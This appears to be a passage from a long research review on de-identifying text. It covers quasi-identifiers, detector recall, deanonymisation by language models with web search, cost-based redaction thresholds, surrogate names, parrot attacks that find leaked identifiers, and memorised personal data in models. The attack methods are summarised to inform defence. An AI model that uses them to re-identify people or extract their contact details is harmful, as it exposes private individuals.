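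### What remains when every direct identifier is gone

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still describes a 37-year-old female nephrologist in Brisbane. A filter that looks for names, phone numbers and record numbers would find nothing to remove, yet very few people fit the description.

Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) built *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* from 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to test filters. Annotators decided which details a filter would have to mask to hide the identity of the person who brought the case. Only 4% of the annotated mentions were direct identifiers, while 63% were quasi-identifiers. An identifier counts as masked only if the filter removes every mention of it, since one remaining mention reveals it.

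Presidio's overall recall on these judgments was 0.71, but its recall on direct identifiers was 0.46 because it missed every court case number. A token classifier trained on the judgments reached 1.000 on direct identifiers and 0.916 on quasi-identifiers. It still missed about one quasi-identifier in twelve, including mentions of regional courts, which are clues to where the applicant lives.

In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026), Oh, Kim and colleagues masked 144 of the judgments in several ways, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to infer facts about each person mentioned, such as age, nationality, occupation and location. The last column shows the share of those facts that the model could no longer recover.

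| Masked by | Recall, direct identifiers | Recall, quasi-identifiers | Facts protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token classifier trained on the benchmark | 0.997 | 0.923 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.396 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted | 1.00 | 0.956 | 0.430 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 1.00 | 0.990 | 0.650 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 1.00 | 0.991 | 0.674 |

Four filters had perfect recall on direct identifiers, but the share of facts they protected ranged from 40% to 67%. The trained classifier did worst, partly because it was trained to protect only the applicant, while judgments also describe witnesses and other parties. Even for the applicant, it protected only 38% of facts. The more protective models also rewrote or removed more text. GPT-4.1's output scored 0.754 for readability and preserved meaning, compared with 0.874 for the classifier's.

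Other tests give similar figures. Oh and colleagues report that Staab and colleagues could still infer 66.3% of personal attributes after a filter had removed named entities. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of the information in a set of medical records could still be inferred after Microsoft's Azure service had removed the personal data. An earlier version of the paper reported 89%, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on how researchers measure inference.

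Working out that someone is a married Turkish man does not identify him. Two experiments in 2026 went on to measure identification.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, ran 222,949 notes from a New York hospital through Philter, a widely used clinical tool for removing identifiers. They then trained a small language model on the filtered notes to predict the patient's sex, borough, area income and type of insurance, and the month and year of the note. The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. For the borough, it scored 78 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 83 when it read the original notes and 59 when it saw only the diagnosis.

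The researchers then looked up patients who matched the predicted facts and picked one at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, 37 times the rate from guessing the most common value for each fact. The attack assumes the attacker has a complete list of the hospital's patients and a large set of training notes with known answers, which few outsiders have. Philter also misses some identifiers, so those left in the notes may have helped.

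Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and warn of more than 800,000 exposures. This does not follow, because the rate depends on how many people match each set of facts, and a list of 278 million people would contain far more matches than a list of 170,283 patients. However, their method picks at random among the matches, and a real attacker could do better by using other information to narrow them down.

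Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether language models with web search could identify interviewees from transcripts. They used a model to write 822 interviews about work, based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and removed all people's names from the text. The five best model configurations each identified 47–48% of the interviewees. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% without search, from what they had learned in training.

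Wen and Li then ran Presidio on 143 of the interviews. At least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them, and average accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. Presidio had changed 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were in ordinary phrases describing a role, a project and a period of time. All 143 interviews came from the roughly three-fifths in which at least one model had already identified the person, and everyone in the set had a public profile. The result therefore shows how little masking helps people who are already findable, but the 85.3% is a poor estimate of an average person's risk.

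Real interviews gave a lower figure. Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic released, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities, so some matches may be wrong. Scientists were easier to find because their research projects appear in publications. In an earlier attack on the same interviews, Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists.

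These experiments also weaken the case for a low recognition factor. All the configurations gave a confidence level for their guesses. For the six strongest that could search, between 89% and 97% of the high-confidence guesses were correct, so an attacker could keep those names and discard the rest. Other models' labels were less reliable. Only 44% of the guesses that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled "High" were correct, compared with 97% of those it labelled "Very High".

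A filter can remove the clues that attackers use, but it has to remove more text. Wen and Li trained a small model to mark the phrases that attackers had relied on. Masking those phrases changed 2.64% of the characters, six times as many as Presidio changed, and reduced the attackers' average accuracy to 35.1%. Higher recall on the usual categories would not have removed these phrases, because they fall outside those categories.

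### Where the threshold should sit

Within the categories a detector does cover, the best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a candidate is personal data, c_FN the cost of missing a real identifier, and c_FP the cost of removing something harmless. Leaving the candidate in place costs p × c_FN on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Removal is cheaper when

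p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss and a false redaction are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.50. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02.

At that threshold, the filter would mask all 20 candidates in the housing note, including the price of the fans and the depot's closing time. If a false redaction counts as 1 and a miss as 50, the weighted error is 10. At a threshold of 0.50, the two misses and one false redaction bring it to 101.

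A threshold of 0.10 would have cost only 5 on this note, because the five lowest-scoring candidates are all harmless. But their scores add up to 0.24, so across many such notes, leaving these candidates in place would cost an average of 0.24 × 50 = 12 per note, while redacting them would cost about 4.8 in false redactions. The rule minimises the average cost, so another threshold can do better on a single document.

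The fitter can't use a note with every candidate masked, so the same weighting can't suit every category. Treating a miss as 50 times as bad as a false redaction is reasonable for the tenant's name. But failing to redact the date of a repair visit reveals little, while redacting it by mistake means nobody turns up. If a miss there is 1.5 times as bad as a false redaction, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.40, and "18 May", which scored 0.38, stays in the note.

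The expected harm from a missed name depends partly on the risk chain, because a leak does less expected harm if nobody can recognise or reach it. Suppose that exposing a name would do 5,000 times as much harm as a false redaction. In a public release with placeholders, the probabilities of recognition and access are both 1, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 5,001, or 0.0002. With surrogates and limited access, each probability is 0.1, so the expected harm of a miss falls to 50 times that of a false redaction and the threshold rises to 0.02. An operator who accepts a low recognition figure without testing it will therefore set a higher threshold and leave more names in the text.

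Developers can build the cost ratio into training as well. Pilán and colleagues trained their classifier with a miss counting as 1, 5 or 10 false alarms. On the judgments they set aside for tuning, the results were:

| Cost of a miss in training | Precision | Recall, direct identifiers | Recall, quasi-identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.847 |
| 5 | 0.843 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.993 | 0.936 |

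Nearly all the gain was in quasi-identifiers, because the classifier was already finding almost every direct identifier.

#### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule works only if p is a true probability, so that about 2 in every 100 candidates scored 0.02 are personal data. Many detectors' scores are not true probabilities. Presidio, for example, gives the maximum score to any string with a valid checksum. An operator can correct this by labelling a sample of candidates at each score level and replacing the score with the share that were personal data. For a threshold of 0.02 this takes a lot of labelling, since 500 candidates near the threshold would contain only about ten identifiers.

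The correction holds only while the base rate stays the same. The housing note has as many identifiers as look-alikes, so a score of 0.50 means even odds. In a document with 10 identifiers and 1,000 look-alikes, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of 0.01. This is below the 0.02 threshold, so the filter should not remove the candidate, even though a miss counts 50 times as much as a wrong removal. The detector's original score would have to exceed 0.67 to justify removal in that document. An operator who copies a threshold of 0.02 from an archive full of names to ordinary web text will delete far too much.

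The rule also treats each candidate separately, although masking nine mentions of a surname achieves little if the tenth stays. Operators can instead apply the rule to each person, masking every mention of a name once any mention passes the threshold.

### How many test identifiers a recall claim needs

An operator has to measure recall at a threshold before relying on it, and a small test can't establish very high recall. Suppose a detector finds all 300 identifiers in a test. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of no misses would be (1 − m)^300, which is 5% when m is 0.99%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. When a test of n identifiers has no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ n.

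Any misses in the test raise the number of identifiers needed. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a test needs roughly the following:

| Misses found | Identifiers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 3 | 775 |
| 5 | 1,050 |

To support a claim that a filter's miss rate is below 0.1%, a test must include about 3,000 identifiers and the filter must catch them all. A filter that catches all 300 identifiers in a smaller test could still have a recall of 0.99, at which about 18% of documents containing 20 identifiers would leak at least one.

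The limit applies to each category separately. The Oxford records contained only 31 patients' names, so a detector that found all of them could still miss up to 9% of patients' names in similar records. Scaiano and colleagues had street names in just 10 of their 120 documents, and even a perfect score on those 10 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Their formula for the uncertainty in recall, r × (1 − r) ÷ the number of documents, would not show this because it gives zero when the detector misses nothing.

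Clustering weakens a test further. If 300 identifiers come from 15 discharge summaries and the detector tends to succeed or fail on a whole document, the test is closer to 15 trials than to 300, and the upper limit for 15 trials is 18%. Sampling a few identifiers from each of many documents gives a better estimate than labelling a few documents completely.

A larger test sample doesn't help if its text differs from the text the filter will scan. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model trained on i2b2 records that found 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, where tools using dictionaries of names found 97%. Reference labels can also be incomplete. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that the detectors missed and the reference labels omitted, so "zero misses" means only that the detector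 found everything the annotators found.

### What the law requires

IntuitionLabs' *De-Identifying Clinical Notes for LLM Analytics Guide* (2026) summarises the two ways to de-identify records under US health law. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes the 18 listed types of identifier. Under Expert Determination, a qualified statistician certifies that the risk of re-identification is very small. Neither sets a recall figure. Safe Harbor makes no allowance for missed identifiers, and according to the health department's 2012 guidance, no single number defines "very small".

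A hospital could satisfy Safe Harbor and still release notes from which a model can infer a patient's sex and borough. Pilán and colleagues call removing Safe Harbor's 18 types of identifier de-identification rather than anonymisation, because the list does not cover every detail that could identify someone in combination.

Under the broader European test, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Ford and colleagues explain that under both EU and UK law, data stripped of direct identifiers usually remain personal data, because a unique sequence of events can still identify the patient. Whether data are identifiable can also depend on who holds them.

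The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this last point in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that such data are personal for a recipient only if the recipient has reasonable means of identifying people. The data remained personal for the agency, which could match the codes to names and still had to tell people about the transfer.

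The European Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data is still under negotiation, so the existing test applies.

That test can become harder to pass without any change to the text, because the means of identification that are "reasonably likely" to be used depend on the technology available. On the 143 interviews in *AgentDoxx*, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Masking the interviews with Presidio reduced these figures to 27% and 79%. An organisation that judged its archive anonymous against the older model would have to reassess it against the newer one.

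Some regulators limit re-identification risk rather than setting a minimum recall. According to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend a maximum risk of 0.09 for the drug trial reports they publish. This is about 1 in 11, the chance of picking the right person from a group of 11 who share the same details. The study's analysts calculated risk from recall, measured on a sample of pages, and an estimate of how many people shared each set of details. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval exceeded 0.09, they had to alter the report further. Under this method, a report on a rare disease needs higher recall than one on a common disease because its patients are more distinctive.

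## Can invented replacements hide the identifiers that a detector misses?

The risk estimates in the last section assumed that a reader recognises 10% of missed identifiers as real when surrogates surround them. Experiments have found rates from 0% to 68%, depending on the reader and the method they use.

### One note in three versions

In this invented hospital note, the detector finds every identifier except the neighbour's name, Karim.

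| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Leila Haddad, 46, came in on 3 March 2025 with chest pain. Her record number is 4471902. Her neighbour Karim drove her. Dr Whitlock saw Haddad again on 17 March. |
| Placeholders | [NAME], 46, came in on [DATE] with chest pain. Her record number is [ID]. Her neighbour Karim drove her. Dr [NAME] saw [NAME] again on [DATE]. |
| Surrogates | Samira Nassar, 46, came in on 24 March 2025 with chest pain. Her record number is 8120357. Her neighbour Karim drove her. Dr Osei saw Nassar again on 7 April. |

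Any reader can tell that Karim is a real name when it is the only one left among placeholders, but not when it appears alongside surrogate names for two other people.

Surrogates can also hide the part of an identifier that a detector misses. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) shows an invented message that Presidio processed in several ways. Presidio caught the street and town in "123 Maple Street, Springfield" but missed the house number. In the tagged version, "123" appears before a location tag and is plainly real. The version with surrogates reads "123 Oak Drive, Rivertown", so the real number looks like part of an invented address.

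### Making surrogates convincing

Dates have to move together to preserve the intervals between them. Both dates in the note moved by 21 days, so the follow-up still comes two weeks after the first visit. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (Callahan, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital archive that applies one random shift to all of a patient's records. *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of real clinical notes with surrogate identifiers, uses shifts of 3 to 90 days and computes each one from the patient's identifier, so the same patient always gets the same shift. A shift can also change the weekday. Both 3 March and 24 March 2025 were Mondays, but a shift of 20 days would have landed on a Sunday. If the note also said "Monday", the mismatch would show that the date was invented.

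To hide missed names, invented ones have to suit the person and the place. In 2023, Stanford's system matched surrogates to the original name's gender but not its ethnicity. A system like that might change Leila Haddad to Ruth Pemberton, and a missed "Karim" would then look slightly out of place. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, built a system for Dutch hospitals that picks mostly Dutch names and a smaller share of foreign ones, to resemble the patients' names. Surrogates from an English generator would have made any missed Dutch names stand out.

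Invented numbers have to keep the format of the real ones. *SHIELD* encrypts record numbers while preserving their length and character structure. If the real numbers follow a checksum, as card numbers do, the invented ones should too, or a program could pick out the real ones by computing the checksum. But a realistic number may belong to somebody. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, consider it reasonable to mask identity numbers and email addresses in a form such as "nxxxxx0" instead. Such a mask can't match a real person, but a missed email address would stand out beside it almost as much as beside a placeholder.

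Surrogate software also makes mistakes. Bao and colleagues work for Custodian Labs, and two of them judged 197 surrogates from the company's product. They agreed that 65% were well formed and 23% were defective, and disagreed about most of the rest. The defects included masks, cut-off words and values that contradicted the surrounding text.

### Who can find the leaks?

Carrell, Malin and colleagues proposed the method in *Hiding in plain sight* (2013) and tried it on 81 progress notes, 31 from oncology and 50 from family practice. Two trained chart abstractors and an informaticist read the notes. The surrogates hid about 90% of the missed identifiers in text with average or high densities of identifiers. This figure may not hold for notes with few identifiers, because they contain fewer surrogates to hide the missed ones.

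In 2019 the same group reported a much stronger attack on 800 real outpatient notes from Washington State. They called it a parrot attack, because the attacker copies the hospital's own procedure:

1. The attacker marks by hand everything that looks like an identifier in half of the released notes. Most of these marks fall on surrogates.
2. The attacker trains a detector on the marked notes. It learns to recognise identifiers in the kinds of phrase where the hospital's detector found them.
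3. The attacker runs the new detector on the other half. It tends to find the surrogates and to skip the awkward cases that the hospital's detector also skipped.
4. The attacker reads the notes and guesses that any identifier the new detector skipped is real.

The attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 leaks, or 68%, and wrongly picked 191 surrogates, so 52% of the guesses were right.

The attack relies on different detectors missing the same identifiers. Bao and colleagues found this pattern when they ran 11 detectors on text that Custodian's product had processed. On the original documents, the detectors found 75.9% of the identifiers that the product later replaced, but only 59.3% of those it left in place. For dates, the figures were 83.5% and 43.0%. Some of the gap arises because the answer keys included items outside the product's scope, such as encyclopaedic names. The rest helps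 an attacker, because an identifier that a detector skips is more likely to be one that the product missed.

The group's next test, published in 2020, used human readers again. Four people, two of them from the institution that supplied the notes, searched 200 notes for leaks. Builtjes and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with five people reading Dutch reports.

| Test | Attacker | Leaks found | Guesses that were right |
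|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, 81 notes | Three readers | About 10% | Not given |
| 2019, 800 notes | Trained detector, then manual review | 68% | 52% |
| 2020, 200 notes | Four readers | 27% on average | 37% |
| 2026, Dutch reports with 21 leaks | Five readers | 0–14% each | At most 8% |

Summaries of this research disagree. Ford and colleagues state that a reader cannot tell a leaked identifier from the surrogates. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, warn that a machine-learning attack could expose two-thirds of the leaks. They cite the 2020 study of human readers for this figure, but it comes from the parrot attack.

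The warning is accurate for that attack, and Ford and colleagues' claim is too strong even for human readers. The readers in the 2020 study found 23% of the leaked patients' names, and their guesses that a patient's name was real were right 57% of the time. Organisations' names were the easiest to spot, at 45%, and ages the hardest, at 9%. Readers from inside the institution found 32% of leaks, while outsiders found 22%.

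The Dutch results look better for surrogates, but the test had only 21 leaks. The best reader found three, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 36%. The Dutch detector also misses only about 1.5% of identifiers, leaving roughly 66 surrogates for every leak. That makes a correct guess harder and probably explains part of the low success rate. High recall therefore protects people both by leaving fewer leaks and by surrounding each one with more surrogates.

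Carrell and colleagues projected that replacing detected identifiers with invented ones would raise a detector's effective rate from 94–98% to above 99%. The effective rate is 1 − (1 − recall) × the chance that an attacker finds a leak, so the projection depends on how well the attacker can find leaks.

| Chance that a leak is found | Effective rate at recall 0.94 | Effective rate at recall 0.98 |
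|---|---|---|
| 1 (placeholders) | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.68 (parrot attack) | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| 0.27 (readers, 2020) | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.10 (readers, 2013) | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Surrogates remove only about a third of the risk from a parrot attack. In the last section's example of published discharge summaries, a recognition rate of 0.68 would raise the average number of patients identified from 182 to about 1,240. The lower rate behind the figure of 182 is easier to justify for notes in a secure environment, where staff can stop a researcher from training a detector for such an attack.

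### When the same name appears many times

A missed name is harder to hide if the detector caught other mentions of it. Suppose the detector caught "Leila Haddad" in the hospital note but missed "Haddad" in the last sentence. The patient would first appear in the released note as Samira Nassar, but in the last sentence Dr Osei would see Haddad again. A reader could guess that Haddad is her real surname.

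This weakness comes from using the same surrogate for every mention of a person, which keeps the note readable. Osborne and colleagues compared this consistent policy with a random policy, which picks a new surrogate for each mention, and a Markov policy, which either repeats the previous surrogate or picks a new one, with equal chances. In their example, the detector catches the name of a patient called Sandy six times.

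| Mention | Consistent | Random | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sara | Kim | Sara |
| 2 | Sara | Nisha | Sara |
| 3 | Sara | Cathy | Ann |
| 4 | Sara | Maria | Maria |
| 5 | Sara | Hannah | Maria |
| 6 | Sara | Lin | Maria |
| **Missed mentions that can hide** | **0** | **1** | **3** |

Now suppose the detector missed one mention of "Sandy" in the note. Under the consistent policy, the patient appears as Sara six times and Sandy once. Because the policy allows only one surrogate per person and a good detector catches most mentions, the rarer name is almost certainly the real one.

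Under the random policy, a single missed "Sandy" is one of seven names that each appear once. If the detector misses two mentions, Sandy becomes the only name that repeats. A missed real name is the same every time, so an attacker can look for the name that recurs most. The Markov policy can mislead this search because it repeats invented names too. Maria appears three times, so Sandy stands out only if the detector misses it at least four times.

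The software also scatters the repeated surrogates through the document, because a missed Sandy in the middle of a run of Marias would be easy to notice.

#### The simulations

Osborne and colleagues simulated misses in 3,617 notes from 165 patients at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. They considered only identifiers that could each identify a patient on its own, such as a name, phone number or record number. They counted a document as leaked if the missed mentions outnumbered the repeats of the most common surrogate, except under the consistent policy, where any miss counted as a leak. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs.

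| Miss rate | Documents leaking, consistent | Documents leaking, Markov |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 57.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the miss rate for the second row as 0.5%. *BRATsynthetic* (Osborne, O'Leary and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the same study, gives it as 5%, and the arithmetic supports the preprint. At a miss rate of 0.1%, 72.9% of documents stayed clean under the consistent policy. A rate of 0.5% is like running that risk five times, so if every document were equally risky, 0.729^5 = 21% would stay clean and 79% would leak. Variation in length can only reduce the 79%, because short documents tend to stay clean. A leak rate of 94.2% is therefore impossible at a miss rate of 0.5%.

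The Markov policy fails at high miss rates because it can hide only a few misses. The median note had 224 of these identifiers, so a detector would miss about two at a 1% miss rate and about 11 at 5%. Even if all 224 were mentions of one name, the most repeated surrogate would typically appear about eight times, enough to hide two misses but not 11.

Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the Markov policy. The simulation counts every miss under the consistent policy as a leak, although attackers in the experiments found between 0% and 68% of the missed identifiers. It also scatters misses at random, although real ones tend to cluster. The Birmingham notes had so many identifiers because a footer on every page repeated the patient's name and record number. A detector would probably catch that footer on every page or miss it on every page. If it always missed the name, no surrogate would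 repeat often enough to hide it.

The third assumption is that an attacker reads each document separately. The software chooses surrogates one document at a time, and the patients in the study averaged 22 notes each. Someone comparing a patient's notes could look for a name that keeps appearing while the others change.

A test with a real detector gives better evidence on repeated misses. According to Osborne and colleagues, Simancek and Vydiswaran applied the policies to 400 discharge summaries and found that the average name leakage rate fell from 13.1% with random surrogates to 3.8% with Markov ones. This improvement is much smaller than the simulated one at low miss rates.

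### Using the text afterwards

Researchers who receive the notes usually want to extract facts from them, such as diagnoses and drugs. Osborne and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, on notes about opioid use and measured its F1 on four tasks.

| Task | Original | Placeholders | Consistent | Random | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find clinical terms | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
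| Decide whom a statement concerns | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Place an event in time | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.925 |
| Recognise negation | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.972 |

Scores for deciding whom a statement concerns should drop most when a patient's name keeps changing, but they were slightly higher than on the original text. The paper supports its conclusion with a Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether numbers look normally distributed and can't show that the policies perform equally. The scores are better evidence, since no surrogate version scored more than 0.007 below the original.

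Older tools were less robust. A genomic-marker pipeline built on dictionaries and an older kind of classifier gave different results on five of 144 documents. In emergency notes, it sometimes mistook "ER" for the estrogen receptor, a breast cancer marker, after surrogates changed the nearby date, though it had processed the same notes correctly before. The rule-based part of medspaCy, a clinical text toolkit, also changed its decisions about context most under the Markov policy, but the difference was tiny.

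The kind of surrogate can matter more than the policy. Bao and colleagues asked three small language models to identify the broad groups of diagnoses in 250 Spanish case reports. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point with Custodian's surrogates, random surrogates or deletion. When the models had to identify the patient's age group, accuracy fell by 14–23 points with surrogates from Faker, a free library of invented data, which chose ages at random. It fell by 5–7 points when the filter deleted the ages, and by at most 2.4 points with Custodian's surrogates.

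Surrogates can also lower a detector's recall. Bao and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Yeniterzi and colleagues in which the recall of a detector trained on original records fell from 0.978 to 0.816 when it was tested on records with surrogates. The 11 newer detectors lost little recall, finding 75.9% of the replaced identifiers before replacement and 74.7% after. An organisation could therefore still run a second detector after replacement to catch identifiers the first one missed.

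#### Training language models on the result

Inconsistent names could cause more trouble in text used to train a language model. In the Markov example, one patient goes by Sara, Ann and Maria. A model trained on many such notes might become worse at telling which mentions refer to the same person. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that their policies break the links between mentions, but they did not test the effect on language-model training.

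In the closest test, which Bao and colleagues cite, Vakili and colleagues (2022) further trained an existing Swedish BERT model on automatically pseudonymised clinical text. They found no drop in performance on six later tasks. BERT learns by filling in missing words, so it is uncertain whether a model that writes long texts would do as well, especially if names changed within a document. No published experiment appears to have trained such a model under all three policies.

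Two other experiments give mixed results on surrogates in general. *Cloaked Classifiers* (2024) trained text classifiers on original and pseudonymised versions of sensitive data in English and French. In English, almost half the models trained on pseudonymised text beat the one trained on the original, but the French models followed a different pattern. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced names in the questions rather than in the training data. Scores fell by 0.22 to 0.47 on the RGB benchmark, while several models improved on another. RGB tests whether models can answer from documents supplied with the question, and many of its questions concern real people and events, so invented names probably conflict with what the models learned in training.

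If a filter replaces every name it finds with a placeholder such as [NAME], the only real names left for a model to learn in training are the ones the filter missed. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* shows that an attacker can exploit this in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text. It recommends invented replacements because they give a hospital plausible deniability about any particular record.

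### Public name lists and language models

Osborne and colleagues' software takes its surrogate names from Faker, whose lists anyone can download. A name in the released text that is missing from those lists is therefore probably real, whatever the replacement policy. The researchers plan to let hospitals supply private lists instead.

Faker's values are also too typical. Presidio found 78.9% of them, compared with 75.9% of the original identifiers in the same places. Real data contain more unusual names, which detectors miss more often, so the names most likely to leak are the ones least like the surrogates. A hospital could reduce the problem by drawing surrogates from its own patients' mix of names, including rare ones.

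Language models can identify a person from the rest of the text without relying on names. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment by Patsakis and Lykousas, who gave GPT-3 short descriptions of 20 celebrities, about 54 for each. The model identified the person in 72.6% of the original descriptions and in none after consistent replacement. With a better prompt, it identified the person in 69.4% of the descriptions with invented replacements.

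Ochs and Habernal argue that such results greatly overstate the danger, because the model may have memorised the original text or learned about the people during training. Celebrities are an extreme case. An ordinary patient is much less likely to appear in the training data, but the interview experiments in the last section show that some ordinary people can be found too.

A related test gave the opposite result. *SurrogateShield* asked Claude to recover the original values from 100 messages containing surrogates, and Claude recovered none. With 100 trials, the true success rate could be as high as 3%. The test also concerned values that the software had replaced, whereas a parrot attack looks for values the software missed.

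Osborne and colleagues list parrot attacks and attacks by language models among the tests that their policies still need. In 2019 the attacker had to mark 400 notes by hand before training a detector. A language model could now do most of that marking, so the attack takes less work, but its success rate against current detectors and surrogates is unknown.

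## How much personal data do language models memorise, and does filtering reduce it?

Surrogates can hide a missed name from people who read the released text, but a language model trained on that text may still repeat the name to its users. Researchers therefore judge a training-data filter by how much personal data the trained model reproduces. They have mostly studied small open models, because they need to search the training text to confirm that a string came from it.

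### Testing for memorised identifiers

In the standard test, researchers pick an identifier from the training text, prompt the model with the words that came just before it and let the model continue. For a model trained on the housing note, the prompt would end at "Her email is", and a reply of "p.raman@example.org" would count as a match. Researchers usually have the model choose the likeliest token at each step, a method called greedy decoding, so that each prompt has one fixed answer.

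A hit shows what the model could reveal to someone who already has the surrounding text. An attacker without that text can send unrelated or empty prompts and collect any identifiers that appear, which researchers call extraction.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2021 just by sending it queries, and later found that larger models memorise more. The same line of research found that memorisation also depends on the length of the prompt and the number of copies in the training text, according to Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* Estimates of how much training text models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the method, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative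 AI Models* (2026).

Models sometimes complete a training passage correctly without having memorised it, because the text is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on comparable unseen passages. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of its exact completions of training passages reflected predictable text. Testing longer completions largely removes this problem. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, quote rates of 0.74% and 0.02% for 50 tokens from the same experiment.

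Most identifiers are far shorter than 50 tokens, and some are harder to guess than others. A model that has just read "Priya Raman" and her employer's web address could often work out her email address without having seen it, but not her phone number.

### Identifiers that the Pythia models reproduced

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran the standard test on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens. They ran pattern detectors over the corpus and checked a sample of the matches by hand, finding 483 real email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) and North American phone numbers. They then prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item.

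The largest model tested, Pythia-6.9b, reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Parameters | Emails (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 61) | Phone numbers with +1 (of 81) | All (of 483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 32 |
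| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 53 |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 62 |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 66 |

Emails and IP addresses account for nearly all the growth, and neither count rises between the two largest models. The phone-number counts are too small to show a trend. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found very few memorised emails and no memorised phone numbers in two small diffusion models. Models leak parts of a phone number more often than the whole number. Pythia-6.9b got the area code right for 12 of the 61 numbers without a country code, but the full number for only two.

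Shorter prompts produced weaker matches. Subramani and colleagues scored each match from 0 to 1, based on how many single-character edits would turn the model's text into the real identifier. With 10 tokens of prompt, Pythia-6.9b still averaged 0.34. This average overstates how much the model leaked, so exact matches are better evidence. If Priya Raman's address is p.raman@example.org and the model writes info@example.org, the score is 1 − 7 ÷ 19 = 0.63, although the model has revealed nothing about her.

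The test also has no comparison group of identifiers that the models never saw, so some of the 66 hits may be guesses. Because detectors found all 483 identifiers, the test measures how readily models repeat identifiers that a filter would have removed. It doesn't cover the oddly formatted ones that a filter would miss.

#### Memory or inference?

Luo and colleagues argue that most reported leaks are guesses. They tested multilingual models in 32 languages on contact details from the models' public training corpus. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers exactly. They also measured how much of each identifier already appeared in the prompt as an unbroken run. If a web page lists the phone number 020 7946 0001 and then the fax number 020 7946 0002, the prompt for the fax number contains the first 10 of its 11 digits, an overlap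 of 0.91.

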